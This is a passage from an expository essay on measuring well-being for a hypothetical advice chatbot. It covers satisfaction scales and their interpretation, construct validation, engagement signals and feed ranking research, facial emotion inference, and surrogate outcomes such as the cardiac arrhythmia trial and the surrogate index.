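Plant replies that Bond and Lang showed what would follow if people used a strongly curved scale, but gave no evidence that people do. He thinks people have a good reason not to. Someone who answers a survey wants the researcher to understand her, but she cannot ask what the numbers mean. Her position is similar to a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which strangers have to meet in New York without being able to communicate. Many people choose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon because they expect others to choose it. Plant argues that the equivalent choice on a happiness scale is to use equal steps, with 0 and 10 at the realistic extremes, because nobody could guess a curve that a respondent had made up.

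This explains why equal steps would be sensible. To test whether people use them, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States. After answering a standard satisfaction question, participants saw a line with a slider for each answer from 0 to 10. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and the others started in random positions. Participants moved these until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers.

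To summarise the result, Kaiser and Lepinteur take the gaps between neighbouring answers as shares of the whole scale and compute

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible).

C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. Sliders left in their random positions would give about 0.3. Among participants who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for people who said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave similar figures.

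| How the spacing was estimated | Average C |
|---|---|
| Participants place sliders for each answer | 0.17 |
| Participants state the size of each gap | 0.12 |
| Some participants are told to use equal steps, and their answers are compared with everyone else's | 0.12 |
| Participants rate how tall they are, then give their height | 0.14 |
| Participants rate their weight, then give it in figures | 0.17 to 0.24 |

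In the example of the two chatbot groups, a 9 would be worth 12 if each step up to 7 were 1 unit and each of the last three were 2.5. The scale would then be 14.5 units long, and the gaps, as shares of that length, would have a standard deviation of 0.047. Dividing this by 0.3, the largest possible value on an 11-point scale, gives a C of about 0.16, close to the average in the slider study. By Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula, a C of only about 0.05 is enough to wipe out B's lead, so the company should not rely on that half-point difference.

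Most published results are harder to reverse, because few of them compare a group split between extremes with a group in complete agreement. Kaiser and Lepinteur recomputed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some order-preserving transformation could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of them, which supports much of Bond and Lang's warning. When they allowed only transformations no more uneven than the average they had measured, the share fell to about 25 per cent. Almost none of the estimates that the papers' conclusions rested on and that were significant at the 5 per cent level could be reversed in this way.

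The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. For example, the amount of extra income that would make up for unemployment changed a lot under modest distortions. A large, precise study could therefore show that a version of the chatbot raises satisfaction and still leave the company unsure whether the gain outweighs a loss elsewhere.

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald published a paper in 2022 that followed tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. The less satisfied people were with a job, a home or a partner, the more likely they were to leave, and each step down the satisfaction scale raised that likelihood by a roughly similar amount. This is consistent with each step representing an equal change in satisfaction, but only if the tendency to leave grows in proportion to dissatisfaction. If people tolerate mild dissatisfaction and leave when it becomes severe,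 the same pattern would suggest that the steps are unequal.

Testing Bond and Lang's point about people who give the same answer requires other evidence. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) used the time people take to respond. Someone well above the threshold for "very happy" picks it quickly, while someone near the threshold hesitates, so response times can reveal differences between people who give the same answer. In their online survey, response times contradicted the usual bell-curve assumptions in some cases but were broadly consistent with the conclusions researchers had drawn using those assumptions. Kaiser and Lepinteur also asked people to rate their satisfaction both in whole numbers and on a continuous scale, with nearly identical results.

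### The same number from different people

Random differences in how people use a scale don't bias a large average, because generous and strict graders cancel out. But comparisons between groups are biased if one group grades more strictly than another. Plant reviews attempts to detect this with vignettes, which are short descriptions of an invented person whose life everyone rates. In one, John is 63, widowed and short of money for extras, has heart trouble, and sees his children and grandchildren regularly. If Danes rate John's life higher than Italians do, Danes may be more generous graders, and researchers can adjust the Danes' ratings of their own lives downwards.

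Adjustments of this kind moved Denmark from first to third among a group of European countries, but the average country shifted by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Plant infers that differences in scale use might reorder countries with similar scores, but could not put Afghanistan level with Finland. The method assumes that everyone sees John's life in the same way, which is doubtful. About 30 per cent of Germans rated him satisfied or very satisfied, and about 20 per cent rated him dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have used the scale in the same way but disagreed about how widowhood and grandchildren affect his life.

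Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) tried to get around this with calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that people rate the darkness of two grey circles and give average answers of 2 and 8, while the woman, who avoids the ends of the scale, gives 3 and 7. Moving her answers 50% further from the midpoint of 5 makes them match the averages, and turns a satisfaction rating of 6 into 6.5. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use, some of which were correlated with characteristics such as age or education. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results but not others. The correction works only if people use the scale the same way when rating their lives as when rating circles.

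The OECD considered Bond and Lang's critique and these replies when it prepared its guidelines. It concluded that research over the past decade shows that subjective well-being data are meaningful for outcomes that matter to policy, and it cited the work of Benjamin and colleagues as a way to handle differences in scale use without discarding the data. Governments mostly use such data to compare large groups. A company that adapts a chatbot to each user would rely on single answers, and it could not tell from a high rating whether the person is contented or just rates generously.

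### How people arrive at their numbers

Most of this evidence comes from statistical analysis of people's answers. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) instead asked 100 UK adults to think aloud while answering. They recruited through personal networks, social media and word of mouth, and looked for variety in age, income and occupation. Such a sample can show different ways people use a scale, but not how common each way is in the population.

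Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and opened with a life-satisfaction question or Cantril's ladder, chosen at random. The interviewer then asked what had gone through the person's mind, what period they had considered, and what sort of life they would have rated differently. Near the end, people looked at drawings of scales with equal and unequal steps and picked the one closest to their own. Four of the researchers, from different disciplines, developed a shared set of codes using ten transcripts before dividing up the rest.

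When rating their lives, most people thought only about their own circumstances, or at most those of a partner and close family. Some consulted their feelings and then found reasons, while others went through a list. One 30-year-old man earned more than average but gave himself a 5 because he had moved back in with his parents and had too little time for hiking. Few people pictured a different life for each number on the scale.

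They also answered about different periods, with 38 per cent considering their life at present, 17 per cent the past few years and 12 per cent their whole life. Older people were more likely to think of their whole life, and some of them said they would have given a lower number for life right now, because their health was failing or their friends were dying. Fabian and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the well-known finding that satisfaction falls in middle age and rises again later.

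Many people would not go above 8 because they thought life could always be better, even when they could not say how. The few who gave a 10 described lives much like theirs, with security, good company and enjoyable work. Fabian and colleagues concluded that the people at 8 were just as satisfied but graded more strictly. That conclusion rests partly on the interviewers' impressions. If it is correct and the woman is already at 8, the company may see no change in her answer however much the chatbot's advice helps her.

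One woman with severe long COVID gave herself a 7 because she could work part time again and walk her dog for 20 minutes. In 2019, when she was running half marathons, she would have said 7 or 8. She told the interviewer that the two scales were totally different and that her life had been much more satisfying before. Someone who saw only her numbers might conclude that she had adapted to her illness.

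Plant is more optimistic about comparisons over time. He notes that people's scores recover fully after some events, such as bereavement, and only partly after others, such as losing a job. If people reset their scales after every shock, he argues, scores should recover fully after all of them. He also cites a study in which about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their lives had got better or worse while their scores had moved the other way. Even if every such mismatch came from a changed scale, none of the effects examined, such as those of income and unemployment, would have changed sign. This is reassuring about broad patterns in large surveys, but less so for studies of people who have just been through an upheaval. Fabian and colleagues had only one clear case of that kind.

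When shown the drawings, the interviewees chose every type of scale, and few chose equal steps. Two small classes of psychology students in Germany, 23 people in all, gave similarly varied answers. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, a newer account of the interviews, also reports that people rarely described their scales as linear. In the slider study, by contrast, about 36 per cent said they had wanted equal steps, and most of the others departed from equal steps only slightly. The two findings are compatible, because choosing a curved drawing does not show how strong the curve is, which sliders measure better. The sliders could not have detected a change in scale like the long COVID patient's, because each person placed them only once.

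A designer, then, probably has more reason to worry about changes in what the numbers mean than about unequal steps. If the company assigns users to versions of the chatbot at random, strict graders will be spread about evenly between them. But random assignment does not help if one version changes how its users grade. If a chatbot persuades the woman to expect nothing from her sister, she might give a higher score because her standards have dropped.

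### Testing whether a question measures what its name says

Suppose the designer writes the survey item "How far has your sister forgiven you?" The item's construct validity is the degree to which it measures forgiveness and not, for instance, the respondent's general mood. The designer cannot observe forgiveness directly, so she tests whether the answers follow the pattern she would expect if the item measured it.

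When a survey asks women whether their sisters have forgiven them, the answers should agree with other measures of forgiveness, such as the sisters' own accounts. They should be largely unrelated to things that have little to do with forgiveness, such as how cheerful a woman was that morning or how keen she is to make a good impression. If cheerful women report being forgiven whatever has happened between them and their sisters, the question measures cheerfulness. The answers should also predict behaviour, so women who report being forgiven should be more likely to spend the next holiday with their sisters.

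Ed Diener and colleagues tested their Satisfaction With Life Scale in this way in 1985. Its five items correlated at 0.62 and 0.66 with Cantril's ladder, where 1 is perfect agreement, and hardly at all with a measure of people's wish to look good. The results on quitting jobs and leaving partners are evidence that people's answers can predict what they do. Fabian and colleagues also found that people with better lives tended to give higher numbers and could explain them coherently.

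Diener's scale has done less well on stricter tests. Fabian and colleagues cite a review of three decades of research on the scale, which found that its averages could be compared between men and women but not between age groups or cultures. They also cite evidence that it distinguishes poorly between people who score near the top, which fits what the interviewees said about refusing to go above 8.

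### Can validation work without independent access?

All these tests compare one indirect sign of well-being with others. We have no known amount of well-being to check a measure against, as we can check a kitchen scale with a known weight. A sceptic can therefore object that agreement between questionnaires shows only that they measure something in common, which might be a cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high numbers.

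The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron answered part of this worry in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016). They argued that the logic of validation is reasonable, because it bases trust in a measure on how well the measure fits with everything else people know. The measure should come from a plausible theory of the thing measured, people's answers should follow the pattern the theory predicts, and the scores should vary in line with other knowledge. The first makers of thermometers had no independent way to check temperature either. They compared instruments with one another and with what they knew about boiling and freezing, and improved instruments and theory together.

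Alexandrova and Haybron complain that well-being researchers often check that a questionnaire correlates with other questionnaires and with income or health, but pay little attention to philosophical theories of well-being. For the woman with the flattering chatbot, a satisfaction scale and a measure of her moods would both go up. The two measures would agree, and both might predict that she keeps using the chatbot, but these results don't address the possibility that she is worse off because she believes something false about her family. To account for that possibility, a researcher needs a theory on which false beliefs can make a life worse, and a measure of what she believes.

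In *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023), Victor Lange and Thor Grünbaum argue that whether validation can answer the sceptic depends on how one thinks theories of well-being are justified. Naturalists hold that scientific findings help show what well-being is, so there is reason to trust a measure that fits a growing body of findings, as there was with thermometers. Non-naturalists hold that people learn what well-being is by reflecting on cases such as Nozick's experience machine, and that findings about questionnaires are irrelevant. On that view, no set of correlations can show that a scale measures well-being, because the correlations would look the same if the scale measured something else that usually accompanies it.

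Philosophers who let the data help settle what well-being is have to accept that results from a popular scale might one day override a considered judgment about the experience machine. But if they don't let the data affect their theory, they can't use construct validation to answer the sceptic.

It seems possible to use reflection to decide what matters and data to decide how to detect it. Someone who has concluded that friendship is part of a good life can still test whether a questionnaire about friendship agrees with what the respondents' friends say. Such tests support the claim that the questionnaire detects friendship, but not the claim that friendship is good for the person who has it, which the sceptic can still question.

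The chatbot's designer faces the same limit when the woman answers 8. With enough work, the designer can show that the 8 reflects satisfaction rather than a good mood or a habit of giving high scores. To treat it as evidence that the advice was good for the woman, the designer also has to defend the view that being satisfied with your life, for whatever reason, is a large part of your life going well.

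## Inferring inner states from what people do

The company can ask only a few users at a time "How satisfied are you with your life?", or a similar question, and many of them will ignore it. But its logs record every user's behaviour, including how long the woman stayed, what she asked next and whether she came back the following evening, and they cost almost nothing to keep. Designers therefore try to infer from these logs what people feel and want.

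### Choices as evidence of preferences

Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that someone who picks one thing when she could have had another prefers the thing she picked. They call this revealed preference. Under this assumption, a user who watches a video to the end wanted to watch it. The assumption is convenient for platforms because a general aim is too vague to act on. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that the goal of keeping users entertained does not determine which post to show a particular person next. A platform can make that choice by predicting which post the person will click.

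In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) draw on a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms to describe how platforms rank posts using predictions of what users will do. A program estimates how likely a user is to click on a post, like it, comment on it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and ranks the posts by the total. Ranking posts this way keeps people on a platform longer. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram.

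But people also click on things they don't want. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Choices also depend on how a company presents them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72 per cent of people switched it on, but when it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. If everyone had acted on a settled preference, the two figures would have been about the same.

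### A user with an impulsive and a reflective side

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side, which reaches for the next item, and a reflective side, which thinks about how to spend the evening.

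After each item in a feed, the user's impulsive side takes over with probability p, and she goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Her reflective side stays interested with probability q after each item. While it is interested, an average item is worth v to her, and she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her, and she still gives up W for each one.

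The reflective side is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive side then carries the user through another p/(1 − p). If she visits at all, her expected session length T and net benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
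|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

The platform observes only the length of the user's sessions, which nearly doubles while her benefit falls by nine-tenths. She then quits because another visit would leave her worse off than staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the platform's heaviest users.

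The session would be just as long if the content had improved instead. If the platform leaves p at 0 and raises q to about 0.947, so that the user stays interested for longer, she also views 19 items, but her benefit is 19 rather than 1. Nothing she does during the session distinguishes the two cases.

Moreish content is often also better, so removing all of it would be a mistake. Suppose each item's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68, where she views 12 items per session and gains a benefit of nearly 15. A platform that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.95, where she views about 30 items and gains nothing.

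In this model the platform is designed only to benefit its users, but it fails because it misinterprets their behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate p or q for any real platform, though, and the sudden quitting depends on users correctly predicting how a visit will turn out. Someone who underestimates how easily she gets drawn in would keep visiting even though the visits left her worse off.

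The model also defines the user's real preferences as those of the reflective side. A hedonist could object that any pleasure the impulsive side gets from the last nine items should count too. The definition is easier to defend if the woman with the chatbot stays up until two rereading her sister's messages with it and regrets it in the morning than if a user's reflective side disapproves of all idle fun.

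### One button as an anchor

Besides session length, platforms can use replies, likes, pauses and complaints as evidence of value to users. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a method for estimating how strongly each behaviour indicates value, and applies it to notifications sent to millions of Twitter users.

They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if she does not. The quantity they want a system to score is P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that she values the notification given everything she did with it. Because nobody observes V, the logs alone cannot settle whether people reply out of interest or out of anger. The designer has to assume the meaning of at least one behaviour, which Milli and colleagues call the anchor. They chose a button labelled "See less often" and assumed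 that nobody presses it on a notification she values:

P(V = 1 | pressed "See less often") = 0.

A simplified example shows how the button helps to interpret the other behaviours. Suppose people press it on 2 per cent of the notifications they open but don't value. If they press it on one of 1,000 notifications they opened and replied to, about 50 of those were unvalued, so a notification that gets a reply has about a 95 per cent chance of being valued. If they press it on five of 1,000 notifications whose videos they watched, about 250 were unvalued, so the chance is about 75 per cent.

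The method requires people to press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else they have done. Pressing it must not lead to any of the other behaviours, which is plausible because the press is usually the last thing someone does with a notification. A press must also be equally strong evidence about the notification's value whether or not the person opened it first.

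The designer also needs a figure like the 2 per cent. To estimate it, Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough estimate that needs care, because an algorithm built to attract clicks may get more clicks without providing more value.

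Their model put the probability of value at 65 per cent after a click, 77 per cent after a watched video, 93 per cent after a reply and 95 per cent after someone had lingered for more than 12 seconds. An earlier version had given only 25 per cent for a watched video, well below the 50 per cent they had assumed before seeing any behaviour, so it treated watching as a sign of dislike. They traced the problem to the earlier version ignoring that some people press the button after opening a notification and finding that they don't want it. In the example above, using a pressing rate of 1 per cent for everyone, whether or not they had opened the notification, would give an estimate of 500 unvalued videos from the five presses instead of 250.

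Milli and colleagues found the mistake because the estimates looked wrong, and they accepted the final model partly because its estimates matched their expectations. This is a weak test, since people can revise a model until it gives the results they expect. To establish construct validity, they recommended checking the estimates against surveys of what users value, but they did not do so in this paper.

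The anchor can fail. Someone who enjoys a friend's posts may press "See less often" because the notifications interrupt her at work. The model then counts valued notifications as unvalued and treats any other behaviour that tends to accompany those presses as evidence of low value. Some people also use such controls strategically. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or a cause. Cunningham and colleagues also found that on most platforms only a few per cent of users use any ranking control besides following accounts, so the presses come from a small and possibly unusual group.

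People may also fail to press the button on things that are bad for them. A man in an ongoing argument replies to every post and never asks to see fewer, which makes replies look like a sign of value. If the chatbot had such a button, the woman would have no reason to press it on a reply that flattered her. The model would learn to avoid what users notice and dislike, but rate the flattery as valuable. Milli and colleagues considered using likes as a positive anchor but rejected them because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely.

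### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Researchers can also test engagement against people's own judgments of what they saw. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and hid the page so the user could not read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

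The chronological list helps separate the algorithm's effect from people's own choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both lists, so any extra anger in the algorithm's list must come from the ranking. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers spread. By convention, researchers call a difference of about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

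| Judgment by the reader | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

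Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking. In the audit, that ranking was hardly better than no ranking at showing people what they said they wanted, and for politics it was worse. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the changes that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

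In an exploratory analysis, the researchers selected for each person the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see out of about twenty. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, and they made readers happier. But they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. People saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other side as before. Because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to select from, half of them picked for engagement, they could not tell whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

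A defender of revealed preference can argue that survey answers are no more trustworthy than clicks, because people may tell researchers they dislike political fights when they enjoy them. The audit cannot rule this out. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey, and they may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. The audit does show that clicks and answers differ enough that a designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

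In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the feed and people's general values. In autumn 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and compared each person's own values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted among those accounts' posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and when the study was repeated, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

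Likes and reposts agreed fairly well with people's values, but replies did not. The correlation for replies was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts that offend them and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this directly, and their evidence on replies is thin because only about 65 (6.8 per cent) of the 961 acts of engagement they recorded from 149 people were replies.

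These results are in tension with the 93 per cent that the anchor model assigned to replies. Both could be right, since a person can be glad to have seen a post that offends her values. But that figure depends on angry people pressing "See less often" as readily as uninterested people do, which now looks doubtful.

### Predicting the answers people would have given

Many platforms combine surveys with behavioural data. They ask a random sample of users about single posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict from behaviour and content how everyone else would have answered. Random sampling matters because a small share of users produces most of the clicks, and those users may want different things from the rest. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that they already used such surveys.

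The predictions are poor for individuals. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and people's real answers. At that level, a post with a prediction one standard deviation above average will, on average, receive an answer only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Several platforms also reported that the same model worked better for some subjects or users than for others.

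Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because the program makes so many choices that small advantages add up. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted answers to the "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In later work, it predicted dislike from signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post, and "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3 per cent. This suggests that predicted answers could help the company compare two styles of chatbot advice across a million conversations.

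Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and YouTube has used a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding". People answered differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the match is not independent evidence for those measures. A prediction model can extend a survey to people who never took it, but it will reproduce any flaws in the question.

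### Faces, videos and text

Hibbard's early proposal relied on machines learning to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Software can now track facial movements in detail, so a system could watch users instead of asking them how they feel. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologists Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues challenged the assumption that a person's emotional state can easily be inferred from her face. According to APS's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and concluded that typical studies miss how much people vary in showing emotion in real life. Barrett told The Times in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely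 on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30 per cent for adults in urban cultures.

How much a scowl reveals also depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose the woman is angry in 100 of 1,000 conversations and scowls in 30 of those. If she also scowls in 90 of the other 900, perhaps because she is concentrating, a camera will record 120 scowls. Only a quarter of them will come from anger, and the camera will miss 70 of the 100 angry conversations.

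Other evidence casts doubt on the idea that each emotion has a fixed facial expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. Watching the rest of the body might help. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) argues that people express emotion through coordinated whole-body movements, which vary with the situation.

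Other evidence suggests that facial expressions do carry information about emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But patterns that show up across tens of thousands of videos can still be unreliable when judging one person on a single occasion. A designer could reasonably use facial expressions to compare how much two films amuse an audience, but a chatbot that changed its advice whenever the woman frowned would often be responding to something else.

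Another approach predicts feelings from what people are looking at. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected 61,046 short, silent videos and asked about 13 people per video which of 27 emotions it evoked most strongly in them. For a second set of 26,670 videos, people ranked clips by how pleasant they were. The researchers then trained models to predict these responses from the images.

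The models were trained on viewers' own reports of their feelings rather than an observer's guesses, but they learned the responses of a group. If 79 per cent of viewers are amused by a clip and 14 per cent find it awkward, the model can at best reproduce those shares. It cannot identify which kind of viewer is watching. Mazeika and colleagues warned that their annotations do not accurately represent individuals or a broad range of cultures, and discouraged their use in deployed systems.

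A chatbot has the user's own words, which language models interpret far better than older software did. Their measured accuracy at inferring feelings from those words depends on what their estimates are compared with. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues asked both readers and GPT-4 what emotions the writers of tweets were expressing, and the overall results were similar. Epstein and colleagues labelled the values in X posts with a language model trained on human annotations, and adjusted it for disagreements between annotators. Both studies rely on readers' interpretations of a text. The audit did not ask the people who wrote the tweets what they had felt, so readers and GPT-4 could have made the same mistakes, such as missing a joke.

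To test estimates of users' feelings, the company would need the users' own reports from experience sampling, collected separately from the conversation. If a user types "thanks, that really helps" because she wants to end the conversation, a human reader and a language model will probably both conclude that she feels better. The test would also have to include people who write little or hide what they feel, since a model could do well on average by getting the expressive users right.

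## Predicting long-term outcomes from short-term measures

Even if the company could read the woman's feelings perfectly tonight, it would not know whether she and her sister will be on speaking terms in two years. It has to choose between versions of the chatbot now, so it needs a short-term measure that predicts the later result, which researchers call a surrogate. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades because trials that count deaths can take years. One heart trial shows how badly a reasonable surrogate can fail.

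### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats also prevent deaths. Its investigators recruited 2,309 patients with at least six extra beats an hour and looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent, and randomly assigned these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

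The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs in the trial, 56 had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The investigators stopped both drugs. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

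The extra beats predicted sudden death, but suppressing them would not necessarily prevent it. Heart damage might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, and suppressing the beats would not repair that damage. This could explain why the drugs failed to help, but not why deaths more than doubled. The drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that counting extra beats does not detect.

### Prentice's criterion

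In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Let W be the treatment (1 for the drug, 0 for the placebo), S the surrogate, Y the long-term outcome and X whatever researchers know about the person beforehand, such as age. The criterion is

W ⊥ Y | S, X.

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "given". If researchers already know a patient's surrogate and background, also knowing whether she took the drug should not help them predict her long-term outcome any better.

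Suppose two patients of the same age and condition each have one extra heartbeat an hour. One takes flecainide and the other takes nothing. If the criterion holds, they are equally likely to be alive in a year. It fails if flecainide has also affected the first patient's heart in some other way that makes death more likely.

For the chatbot, a possible surrogate is whether the woman calls her sister within a week. The criterion requires that calls under a new version lead to peace as often as calls under the old one, among otherwise similar women. The criterion fails if the new version gets more women to call by convincing them that they will win the argument.

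### Building a surrogate index

A single short-term measure rarely captures everything that matters for a long-term outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several measures into one prediction of that outcome. They need old data on both people's short-term measures and their long-term outcomes. They also need data on the treatment and the short-term measures from a new experiment, where the long-term outcome has not happened yet.

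Researchers first use the old data to estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term measures and background:

m(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, old data].

Researchers then calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the new experiment and subtract the control group's average from the treatment group's.

Suppose the company surveyed women two years ago about quarrels with their sisters and has now asked whether they are on speaking terms. Of the women who called their sisters within a week, 70 per cent are, compared with 40 per cent of those who did not. The index is therefore 0.7 for a woman who calls and 0.4 for one who does not. In a new experiment, 30 per cent of women call under the current version and 40 per cent under a new one, so the average index is 0.49 for the current version and 0.52 for the new one. The company can predict,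 two years early, that 3 more women in every 100 will be on speaking terms with their sisters under the new version.

The derivation shows what has to be true for this to work. In the treatment group, the average long-term outcome is

E[Y | W = 1, new]

= E[ E[Y | S, X, W = 1, new] | W = 1, new ]

= E[ E[Y | S, X, new] | W = 1, new ]

= E[ m(S, X) | W = 1, new ].

The first step only takes the average in two stages. The next drops W from the inner average, which Prentice's criterion allows. The last replaces the new experiment's unknown averages with those from the old data. The same steps work for the control group. If the groups differ only in treatment, the difference between their averages is the treatment's effect.

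Athey and colleagues call the three assumptions unconfoundedness, surrogacy and comparability.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Nothing except recorded background affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare | Women choose their own version, and the more conciliatory ones choose the new one |
| Surrogacy | Prentice's criterion holds in the new experiment | The new version also changes what women say when they call |
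| Comparability | People with the same short-term measures and background have the same outcomes in both data sets | The old data come from women who had already decided to make peace |

Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. Researchers cannot test the other two assumptions with the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

Unfavorable trial results, like favorable ones, may not apply to patients who differ from those studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the heart trial's result too broadly. The trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack, but many doctors took it as evidence about other kinds of heart disease, for which there were no direct data.

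### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a programme whose long-term results were already known. In the late 1980s, researchers in California randomly assigned welfare recipients either to a job programme called Greater Avenues for Independence or to a control group that could not use its services. In Riverside County, the programme raised the share of people with a job by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years.

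Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results. They built an index from employment, earnings and welfare payments, using records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the old data and ignoring who had been in the programme there. The table compares the index's estimates with estimates that assume the early effect on employment would last.

| Quarters of data available | Early effect, assumed to last (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
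|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
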